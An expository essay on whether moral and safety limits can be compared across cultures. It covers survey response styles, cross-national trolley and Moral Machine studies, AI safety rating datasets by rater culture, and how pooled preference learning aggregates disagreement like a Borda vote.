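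Reversed statements, such as "There is nothing that is really good or really evil in this world", can expose acquiescence. People in a country with a stronger belief in good and evil should agree with this statement less, but people who tend to agree with any statement will agree with it more. The moral vitalism scale originally had three reversed statements. The researchers dropped them because the model didn't fit across countries with all eight statements, and they acknowledge that scores on the remaining five may partly reflect acquiescence. The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire has the same weakness, since agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises the score.

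Other response styles look like DIF instead. Suppose the averages for three questions on a five-point scale are 3, 3.5 and 4 in one country. People in another country hold the same views but choose more extreme answers, one and a half times as far from the midpoint, so their averages are 3, 3.75 and 4.5. A researcher could easily mistake the gaps of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for a difference in moral rules.

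Careless answers can also create false differences if they are more common in some countries. Oshiro and colleagues therefore asked everyone whether they were born on 30 February, had travelled to the Moon three times, and could read and write. Anyone who gave the same answer to all three got at least one wrong. After this and other exclusions, 88% of people who completed the German version remained, but only 55% of those who completed the Chinese one. Both versions still failed, so this kind of carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause.

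A difference that remains after these checks may be a real moral difference, but the answers alone can't confirm it. Oshiro and colleagues had several possible explanations for each misfit, from simple wording effects to a different concept of morality, but no data to choose between them. They recommend interviewing people about how they understand the questions. Researchers could also randomly assign bilingual people to one of two language versions. If answers differed between the versions, the wording would be responsible. If they didn't, a gap between the two countries would more likely reflect a difference between their people.

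Recordings of behaviour avoid the problem of wording but have similar problems. A situation may mean different things in different kitchens. A pan on a gas stove, for example, isn't equivalent to a pan on a hob that switches itself off. This resembles a bad translation, and the engineer can check for it by inspecting the kitchens. The effect of being watched is more like acquiescence. If a camera makes people in one group more careful by the same amount in every situation, she will mistake this for general caution. To distinguish the two, she would need some recordings that people had agreed to but weren't thinking about at the time, such as those from the third week of a long study.

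## Moral dilemmas and observed behaviour across countries

Choosing what to do in a described situation is closer to a demonstration than agreeing with a general statement is, because every option has a drawback. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to do something that kills one other person. An item for demonstrators has the same form, and here the gain from crossing the limit against killing is five lives saved.

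### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors about three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a man can divert a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.

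Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the rates differed considerably. Earlier surveys that compared only the United States with China or Japan may have exaggerated the gap between West and East, because Americans were among the most willing in the West and Chinese and Japanese people were among the least willing in the East.

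A shared order is only weak evidence of a shared limit. The three invented countries below all have the same order. For simplicity, everyone within a country is equally cautious.

| Country | Sacrifice in Switch | Sacrifice in Loop | Sacrifice in Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Y | 60% | 46% | 27% |
| Z | 80% | 70% | 27% |

People in Y are one logit more cautious than people in X in every situation, a difference called impact. People in Z differ from people in X only in having a stricter rule against pushing someone, which is DIF. To tell impact from DIF, we need to compare the gaps between cases.

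In the real data, the gap between Switch and Loop varied a lot among countries with few respondents but settled at about the same value in countries with many. Most of that variation was therefore probably chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with many respondents, which suggests real differences. Switch and Loop behave like two items that work alike relative to each other, while Footbridge resembles the rule in Z. (The researchers measured the gaps on a different scale from the logit, so the match is approximate.)

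The reasons for the different rates are less clear. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to make the sacrifice in societies where it is easy to find new friends and leave old ones (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases). Earlier experiments, all in Western countries, had found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, and seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If people reject the sacrifice to protect their reputation, the countries differ in the penalty for crossing the limit, which is a difference in reward. But Awad and colleagues also suggest that social pressure could make some options morally "unthinkable", which would be a difference in constraints.

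A refusal in a single dilemma can't show whether demonstrators share a safety constraint. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews a model that separates three reasons for refusing: giving little weight to the consequences, giving much weight to a moral norm, and preferring to do nothing. Researchers tell these reasons apart by varying whether acting does more good than harm and whether the norm forbids or demands the action. An engineer varies payoffs in the kitchen for the same purpose.

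### What the Moral Machine measured

The trolley questions were a side feature of a website about driverless cars. In its main game, a car's brakes fail and the user decides which of two groups it kills. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

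Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so users spared the young in about three quarters of the dilemmas between young and old.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters differed mostly in how strongly people held a preference. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and some countries with French influence.

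Countries can differ even when the cluster averages are similar. The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, but it was stronger in countries with stronger rule of law.

These results are better evidence about trade-offs than about limits, because someone dies whatever the user chooses. A person with a firm rule against killing could still refuse to let the car swerve, but the overall preference for staying on course was weak. The outcomes were also certain, whereas most safety limits concern small risks. Two people who would always save five people rather than one might still disagree about how long a pan can simmer unattended.

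### Force, intent and excuses

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) studied what makes a sacrifice less acceptable. They repeated a 2009 American experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries, using the three Moral Machine clusters. Participants rated a sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

In one comparison, the person on the footbridge dies either because someone operates a switch or because someone uses personal force, pushing him with a pole. Personal force lowered the rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. The evidence for an effect was strong in every cluster. However, the researchers tested each cluster separately, so they did not show that the effect is equally large in all three, which metric invariance would require.

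They also tested whether force matters more when the death is a means of saving the five than when it is a side effect. The answer for the Eastern cluster depends on whom the analysis includes:

| Cluster | Extra effect of force, main analysis | Also including people familiar with such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | none (0.11 points the other way) | 0.85 points |
| Southern | 1.00 points | 1.39 points |
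| Western | 1.23 points | 1.17 points |

The main analysis left out 80.6% of the participants, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. Only 323 people remained in the Eastern cluster for this test, instead of the planned 1,800, so Bago and colleagues call the Eastern result inconclusive. Most of the apparent difference between Eastern and Western rules in the first column disappears in the second.

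A second story, about a speedboat and people drowning, gave firm evidence of the extra effect only in the Western cluster. The story was originally written for Americans, and more people in the other two clusters found the material confusing. The difference between clusters could therefore reflect understanding rather than morals.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in two Western societies and eight small-scale ones, including hunter-gatherers and herders. In each story, a character hit someone, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. He either had a reason to do it, or did it by accident or against his own interests.

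Overall, intent raised the odds of a judgment one step harsher by a factor of 5. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in the two Western societies. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba or the people of Yasawa in the Pacific.

The effect of intent varied least between societies for the food taboo, where one might have expected the most disagreement, and most for theft. A rule like the kosher cook's may therefore be one that people everywhere can break by accident, though this inference rests on a single story about food. The 322 participants heard four stories each, so there were only about 16 people per society for each combination of story and level of intent.

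The researchers also asked about excuses for hitting someone. Nearly every society accepted self-defence and necessity, such as hitting someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes largely excused the act in Los Angeles but not at all in Yasawa. No society accepted the attacker's different moral beliefs as an excuse.

If a group judges accidents as harshly as deliberate acts, its members have more reason to keep a wide safety margin, and a program may learn that margin as a stricter limit. This affects whether an engineer can discard a dropped plate in a recording as noise because the person didn't mean to break it. People also accept necessity as an excuse, which suggests that even a rule against hitting people is rarely a hard constraint.

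### Why agreement on averages is not invariance

The table compares the four studies with similar situations in a kitchen. The last column is an analogy, since none of the studies observed people cooking.

| Study | What groups share | Where they differ | Similar case in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problems, 42 countries | The order of the cases and the gap between Switch and Loop | The rates and the gap to Footbridge | All households find the same situations worst, but some are stricter overall and some have an extra rule. |
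| Moral Machine, 130 countries | Mostly the direction of preferences | Their strength | Everyone would break a plate to avoid a burn, but not the same number of plates. |
| Force and intent, 45 countries | Force makes harm less acceptable | Perhaps how much intent adds to this | Everyone dislikes pushing people out of the way, but perhaps not equally. |
| Intentions, ten societies | Self-defence and necessity are excuses | Whether accidents are | Anyone may break a rule to put out a fire, but a slip counts as a violation only in some households. |

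None of these studies tests measurement invariance, since they only compare averages and effects between groups. Bago and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of dilemma, so they couldn't match people on their answers to the other kinds. Everyone in the 42-country study answered all three questions, and the data are public, so invariance could be tested with them. But three questions are barely enough to estimate a one-trait model and leave almost no information for checking whether it fits.

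Averages also hide variation within a country. Suppose people in a country spare the young in three quarters of the relevant dilemmas. Each person might do so three times out of four, or three quarters of them might always do so and the rest never. A Moral Machine session includes two dilemmas about age. In the first case, about 38% of people would spare the young once and the old once, and in the second, nobody would. A robot's engineer would want to know which case applies, because in the second case the country contains two groups with opposite rules.

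Nearly half a million users of the Moral Machine answered questions about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion each changed a preference by less than 0.1 on the probability scale, and none reversed a preference. This rules out large differences between men and women, for example, but not between groups defined by traits the survey did not cover.

The samples are also a problem because people chose to take part. Of the trolley respondents who reported their demographics, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Their average religiosity was 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, so people with strict religious rules were probably rare. If researchers recruit young, secular internet users everywhere, countries may look more alike than they are. Selection could also exaggerate differences if internet users are typical of one country but a small elite in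 another.

### From judgment to action

Even a representative survey would record only what people say they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared such answers with a choice that participants believed might be real. Students at Ghent University in Belgium saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that after 20 seconds the five mice would receive a painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse, but no mouse was actually shocked.

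Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% refrained from pressing the button. Of another 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they would refrain. The difference is almost exactly one unit on the logit scale, as large as that between the invented countries X and Y. A difference of this size could appear between two countries with identical behaviour if survey answers matched behaviour in only one of them.

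The study also cites a 2012 experiment in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. In both cases, people stated stricter limits than they kept.

The students had also rated ten standard dilemmas, but these results are harder to interpret. Among those who only read about the mice, each extra point of approval for sacrifice multiplied the odds of redirecting the shock by 2.14 (p = 0.03). Among those who faced the real choice, the factor was 1.35 and not significant (p = 0.41). The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting behaviour.

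Evans and Brandt objected that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly, and it wasn't significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and added that the study was far too small for such a test. They maintained that the real-choice group alone was large enough to detect a link as strong as the hypothetical one. But the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice, which includes 2.14.

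Two other critics, Plunkett and Greene, argued that researchers designed trolley problems to study how people think, not to predict what a given person will do. That defends trolley problems, but an engineer comparing demonstrators needs to make those predictions.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants either let two of the researchers' assistants receive a real, painful shock or gave one to a third assistant instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants, more than twice as many as in the mouse experiment. The mouse experiment therefore probably found no link at least partly because its sample was small or because it used mice.

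Two other results give less support for inferring limits from dilemmas. Participants' choices did not differ significantly between acting close to the victim and acting at a distance, although personal force lowered acceptability ratings in all three of Bago and colleagues' clusters. The comparison is imperfect because distance and force are not quite the same, and a shock is far less serious than a death. When participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share the harm fairly. Their rule depended on who had already received a shock, so a program that used only the current situation would classify their choices as contradictory.

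None of this shows whether the gap between judgment and action is the same in every country. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) compared British and Chinese participants on real and hypothetical trolley problems. Awad and colleagues report that the Chinese participants were less likely to endorse the sacrifice in Switch. In the real version, participants decided how to distribute extra meals to children, and Bostyn and Roets point out that the children gained meals whatever the participants chose. The real version therefore tested how people allocate a benefit more than whether they would cross a limit on causing harm.

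### Limits on the road

Traffic would be a better place to compare the limits people actually keep. Drivers choose a following distance on every trip, and when turning across oncoming traffic they have to decide which gaps are long enough. Both decisions trade time against risk, and a mistake has real consequences.

However, a comparison between countries only makes sense if road conditions are similar. Suppose two drivers are waiting to turn, and oncoming cars arrive at random. One driver insists on a gap of 8 seconds, and the other accepts 6. With six cars a minute, they wait about 4 and 2 seconds on average. With 18 cars a minute, they wait about 25 and 11 seconds. The same extra caution adds about 2 seconds to the wait on the quiet road and about 15 on the busy one. If drivers in the country with busier roads accept shorter gaps, they may simply face a stronger temptation, like the households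 that would have saved eight minutes instead of two by leaving a pan unattended.

Following distance has similar problems. A gap of 20 metres is one second at 72 kilometres per hour but only two thirds of a second at 108. In dense traffic, another car may move into a 40-metre gap, so drivers don't always choose to follow closely. The speed limit, the weather, the mix of cars and trucks, and the risk of a fine also affect the distance. In the highway test by Qiao and colleagues, the researchers set the limits of 20 and 40 metres themselves, so the test avoids these problems but can't show which distances drivers in different countries choose.

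An engineer would also need to recognise the same driver in several recordings. A camera above a road usually records each car once, for a few seconds. That is enough to estimate how often drivers in each country accept a short gap on similar roads, but not to tell whether those drivers also follow closely. Without knowing this, she can't tell a country's general caution from a habit specific to junctions.

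## Safety ratings of AI output across cultures

AI developers often teach models safety limits through people's ratings instead of recorded behaviour. They show people an answer or a picture that a model produced and ask whether it is safe. Each rater is treated as a demonstrator and each output as an item. As with moral questionnaires, people only state an opinion, but they judge the same kind of output that the limits will apply to.

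### Eight datasets

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their demographics. They followed citations from well-known datasets and searched the papers of major AI conferences. This gave 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets qualified.

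| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Raters per item | Rater variance that culture explains beyond demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI images | 636 | 32 | none |
| CulturalFrames | AI images, for stereotypes | 379 | 3 | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1 | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 18 | 2.1% (not significant) |
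| D3 | Offensive text | 4,309 | 30 | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | 1,039 | 26 | 1.1% |
| Severity | Descriptions of harmful topics | 1,416 | 742 | 3.2% |

Saakyan and colleagues defined culture using a map that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values. The two axes explain over 70% of the differences between countries in the survey. The map groups countries into zones by shared values and history, so the Philippines belongs to the Latin America zone. Where the data allowed, the researchers assigned raters to zones by country of birth or longest residence, because recent immigrants may not share the values of their new country.

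### How much culture predicts

Their multilevel model gives every rater and every item its own baseline. For rater i from zone z and item j, the harm rating is

H_ij = β₀ + β_z + (age, gender, ethnicity) + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here u_i is how strict the rater is compared with similar people, v_j is how harmful the item seems to everyone, and ε_ij is what remains. The zone effect β_z raises or lowers all ratings from a zone by the same amount. (For yes-or-no ratings, the same sum gives the logit of the probability of "unsafe".)

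Likelihood-ratio tests showed that adding β_z to a model with demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were NLPositionality, where 97% of the raters came from one zone, and DIVE. In DIVE, zone predicted the ratings only when the model left out demographics, perhaps because ethnicity and country of birth overlap.

Zone had a modest effect, explaining an average of 5.1% of the variance between raters when the model left out demographics and 4.6% when it included them. Without CulturalFrames, the second average is 2.7%. In D3, raters from the African-Islamic zone gave scores 0.30 points higher on average than raters from the English-speaking zone, and raters from the Confucian zone gave scores 0.19 points lower. But the published variances imply that two raters picked at random from the same zone differ in strictness by about 0.7 points on average. An engineer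 who assumed that everyone in a zone has the same limit would make larger errors than one who ignored the zones.

There is also less evidence for AI output than for text in general. People rated AI output in only four of the datasets, and in one of these, DIVE, culture added nothing. In CulturalFrames, each culture's raters judged their own set of images, and in PRISM, people judged their own conversations. A difference between zones in these two datasets could therefore come from the material, for example if people in one zone asked the chatbot about riskier subjects. That leaves DICES-990, with 119 raters from the United States and India.

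### Stricter about everything, or about different things

Because β_z is the same for every item, the model can only show that one group is stricter throughout. Suppose two groups rate three chatbot answers from 0 (harmless) to 4, and group B could differ from group A in three ways:

| Answer | A | B, stricter throughout | B, stricter about religion | B, stricter and more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
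| How to sharpen a knife | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| How long a pan can simmer unattended | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A joke about a saint | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

The model would estimate the same zone effect of 0.5 points whether B is stricter throughout or objects only to the joke. In the last column, it would estimate zero effect, although the groups disagree about two of the three answers.

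Detecting such disagreement requires a further term w_zj for each combination of zone and item. If the w's vary by more than chance, the groups differ over what is unsafe, which is DIF. Saakyan and colleagues did not test such a term. They tested whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity vary between zones, and found this only in D3, but those effects are also constant across items. In DIVE, DICES-990, D3, CREHate and Severity, raters from several zones judged the same items, so researchers could test for w_zj with existing data, though they would still need an anchor or a similar assumption.

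Other studies suggest that the term would matter. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tested for "differential rater functioning", which is close to testing for invariance. Annotators were more likely to see hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial identity. For AI output, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people in the United States or India. The effects of raters' demographics depended partly on how harmful the conversation was.

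A similar result in *ModelCitizens* (2025) is harder to interpret. Raters from outside the targeted group saw less toxicity than insiders in content about Asians, but more in content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The direction of the difference could depend on the content, but the insiders are also different people each time, so the same pattern would arise if Asian raters were stricter about everything and Black raters more lenient. Comparing how Asian and Black raters judge content about a third group would help separate these explanations.

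Groups can also differ in how strongly they respond to severity. One group might give a mild insult a 1 and a death threat a 4, while another gives them a 2 and a 3. In a factor model, these groups would have different loadings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) introduces two measures of this. The first is whether an item is more likely to be unsafe when a rater gives it a higher score. The second is whether the rater gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones. Either trained raters who follow guidelines or the other crowd raters decide which items count as unsafe.

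Unlike the usual item response models, this approach doesn't assume that all raters share one scale. But it needs that outside verdict, so a group that consistently applies a different limit gets a low score, much as careless raters do. Mishra and colleagues suggest using the measures to select raters, but an engineer who did this without checking why scores were low might remove the people whose limits differ.

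### What the 10% estimate measures

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a rater pool without cultural diversity would wrongly label safe. To do this, they divided the map into four quadrants, one of which combines secular and self-expression values. They counted a quadrant for an item if at least three of its raters had judged the item and, where the data allowed, those raters weren't all of one gender, age group or ethnicity. On rating scales, they usually counted any score above "completely safe" as a vote for unsafe.

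If k of a quadrant's n raters vote unsafe, the method treats the quadrant's true unsafe rate θ as unknown, with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. From this it calculates H, the probability that θ is above one half. The score for quadrant q is the probability that q's majority finds the item unsafe and no other quadrant's majority does:

S_q = H_q · Π (1 − H_r), over all other quadrants r

An item is "culturally sensitive" if S_q exceeds 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. One comment in D3 attacks the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. H is 0.002 for the first quadrant and 0.984 for the second, so S is 0.98 when calculated from these two quadrants.

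Averaged over six datasets, 10.5% of the items met the criterion. This is a share of all items with enough raters, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of the unsafe items. The figure is also the total for all quadrants, so leaving out one quadrant would usually miss fewer items. In D3, leaving out the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 6.5% of the items, but leaving out the secular, survival quadrant would miss only 0.3%, partly because fewer items had enough raters from that quadrant.

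The threshold of 0.5 is also easy to reach. If 8 of 15 raters in one quadrant and 5 of 15 in another vote unsafe, S is 0.54 and the item counts as "culturally sensitive". Suppose both quadrants had the same underlying unsafe rate on every item, and these rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 15 raters per quadrant, about 9% of the items would still count as culturally sensitive by chance. The published average falls to 3.4% at a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% at 0.9.

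In DICES-990, 107 items were rated unsafe only by the traditional, survival quadrant and 23 only by the secular, self-expression quadrant. Chance alone can't explain this imbalance, because it should affect both quadrants about equally. But a constant difference in strictness could. If one group's log-odds of rating an item unsafe are 0.6 higher for every item, an item that 40% of the other group finds unsafe is unsafe to 55% of the stricter group, so the majority label changes. These counts therefore show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that cultures rank the items differently by how unsafe they are.

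The researchers also tried replacing the human raters with language models. On D3, the models' predictions of each quadrant's verdict were not reliably better than always answering "unsafe". A model trained to tell culturally sensitive items from unanimously safe ones scored 0.72 on a measure where a perfect score is 1 and labeling every item sensitive scores 0.67. These models were all small or inexpensive, so stronger ones may do better.

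### Safe but inappropriate

Some disagreement may arise because raters answer different questions. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) separates two of them: whether a response is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate. The dataset has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, in eight languages. Most prompts combine a short question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photo of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving someone a clock sounds almost like the phrase for attending their funeral. Recommending the gift puts nobody in danger, so that answer is safe but culturally inappropriate. Advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore is unsafe, because importing one is illegal there.

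Three local raters judge each sampled answer on safety and on cultural fit. The kosher cook's knife rule would fall mostly under cultural fit, and the unattended pan under safety. If an engineer asked only whether an answer was "acceptable", some raters would consider the knife rule and others wouldn't, and she might mistake this disagreement for a difference in safety limits. Separate ratings could help prevent this mistake, as separating two kinds of freedom did for the Swedish questions about liberty.

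Agreement among raters varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was above 0.91 for raters in Bangladesh and Singapore, and between 0.35 and 0.65 for those in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. For Korean raters, it was above 0.9 on English prompts but only about 0.5 on Korean ones. Parrish and colleagues conclude that one label can't represent a whole country. They also warn that the procedures for settling disagreements differed between countries, which may explain some of the variation.

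The dataset can't show whether raters in different countries share the same limits, because each country's team wrote its own prompts and less than 1% of the prompts appear in more than one country. Teams in India and Bangladesh both asked about eating datura seeds. Because the seeds are poisonous everywhere, this prompt could serve as an anchor in a common set if people know the plant. Teams in Pakistan and Bangladesh both asked about taking a pregnant wife to a graveyard, but a local taboo could easily cause differential item functioning (DIF) on that prompt.

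An automated judge scored three models on the full dataset and usually found more cultural problems than safety problems. On English prompts from Taiwan, one model scored 0.17 for safety and 0.47 for cultural fit (0 is best). These scores are preliminary because the judge missed about two thirds of the violations that people found in the safer models.

### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. They then fit one reward u to everybody's comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model:

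P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree for reasons missing from a reward model's data, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a model that can represent any reward.

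*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people who rank three colours. The same rankings could apply to a kitchen assistant's possible answers to someone who wants to leave a simmering pan unattended. From best to worst, three strict people would rank the answers "No", "Lower the heat first", "Go ahead". Two lenient people would rank them "Lower the heat first", "Go ahead", "No".

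| Answer | Preferred to "No" | Preferred to "Lower the heat" | Preferred to "Go ahead" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "Lower the heat" | 2 | | 5 | 7 |
| "Go ahead" | 2 | 0 | | 2 |

The assistant learns to say "Lower the heat first", although three of the five people want a plain "No". If the developer had left "Go ahead" out of the comparisons, "No" would have won by three to two. The learned limit therefore depends on which other answers the developer includes, even if nobody ranks them first.

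Pooling comparisons differs from pooling demonstrations, where one lenient person can remove a prohibition for everyone. Each rater has a small influence, so a rule that only a few people hold mostly disappears. Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poor students, so it learns to leave the grant out, which seriously harms the few who need it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

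They also tested pooling on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They counted how often each fitted reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% on the harmlessness data and 25.1% on both together.

They propose estimating a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A measure called r² gives the share of the variation that the answers explain. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. An engineer could take a low r² as a sign that she has pooled people or instructions that don't belong together, though it wouldn't show which. In another version, choosing answers by the low end of the spread cut the rate of harmful choices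 from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, trace the mathematics behind the Borda result to a 2009 paper on voting. They show that DPO, which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, also ranks answers by Borda count if everyone ranks all of them and the model starts with equal probabilities. Otherwise, the model's initial probabilities can change the ranking. Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward limited to a weighted sum of features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, a result explained in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have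 since shown that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this.

Other researchers treat the voting rule as a design choice. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that follow other voting rules, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size. These methods change how a developer settles disagreements, but they don't test whether the raters share a safety constraint.

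Comparisons are poorly suited to testing whether groups share the same safety constraints, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out. If one group finds every answer half a point more harmful than another does, both still rank the answers in the same order. An engineer would see no disagreement, although the stricter group might consider every answer unacceptable. The engineer could avoid this by including a refusal among the answers, provided both groups see a refusal as harmless. The stricter group would then choose it more often, which would help show where its limit lies.

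## Whether a failed test matters, and what to do after one

Suppose the tests reject a shared constraint. Psychologists who compare countries often get a similar result, as the moral questionnaires showed, and they disagree about what to do next. Some would give up the comparison, while others think the tests are too strict or check for the wrong thing.

### The dispute over comparing countries

Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, take the strict view that a comparison of average traits is meaningful and unbiased only if the scale has measurement invariance. Otherwise the gap between two groups may come from the questions, as it did with the waiter's tip. Leitgöb and colleagues even write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic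 Approach*, replies that statistics in the social sciences give only probabilities.

The critics include Welzel and Inglehart, the political scientists who created the map of cultural zones. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, attribute much of the failure to arithmetic. If almost everyone in a country chooses the top answer on a scale, the answers hardly vary, so they can't vary much together either. The loadings will then differ from those in a more divided country, even if people in both understand the questions the same way.

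The logistic model of refraining shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two groups both have a = 1 and d = 0, with the payoff left out, but differ in caution. People in the first group have a caution near 0, so they refrain about half the time, and that share rises at a rate of about 25 percentage points per unit of caution. People in the second group have a caution near 3, so they refrain about 95% of the time, and the rate is only about 4.5 points. A researcher who fitted the factor model's straight line to each group would find a loading about five times as large in the first group, although both groups follow the same formula.

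Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) answer in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already exist. The engineer's logistic model also allows for the curve, so this objection is much weaker in the kitchen example. It still applies in part, because a group that hardly ever crosses a limit provides little information under any model. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) repeat in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that the failures are an artifact of unequal averages, but they aim the criticism mainly at the standard version of the test.

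The critics also argue that a scale is good if it predicts what it should. In *The Mismeasure of Culture*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined ratings by people in 30 countries of eight statements about whether their society is fair. The scale failed the usual tests, and it fitted worst in countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where most people agreed that the system was unfair. Yet countries' unadjusted average scores correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's governance indicators. Adjusting the scores by alignment, the method that keeps most parameters nearly equal, moved Türkiye, Serbia and Greece slightly above India and weakened the correlations with two of three outside measures.

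A correlation like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because bias can produce it too. Suppose four countries have average caution of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their fire regulations have strictness of 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.6. Now suppose people in countries with stricter regulations also act more carefully on camera, which adds half the strictness value to each country's measured caution. The measured correlation rises to 0.81. If the camera effect instead subtracted that amount, the correlation would fall to 0.12.

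*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, reports the same pattern from a simulation calibrated to their data. Meuleman and colleagues had earlier made the general point that checking a scale against outside measures already assumes comparable scores. Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that the usual test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they also present evidence that bias can affect results that fit the theory.

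One result from Kusano and colleagues may be an example. Their scale includes a reversed statement, that society "needs to be radically restructured", so agreeing with it counts against a belief in fairness. Agreement with this statement correlated more strongly with bad governance (0.72) than the whole scale did with good governance. That would happen if people in badly governed countries were more inclined to agree with any statement. The researchers take the result as a reason to keep the reversed statements, which seems right whether or not this is the explanation.

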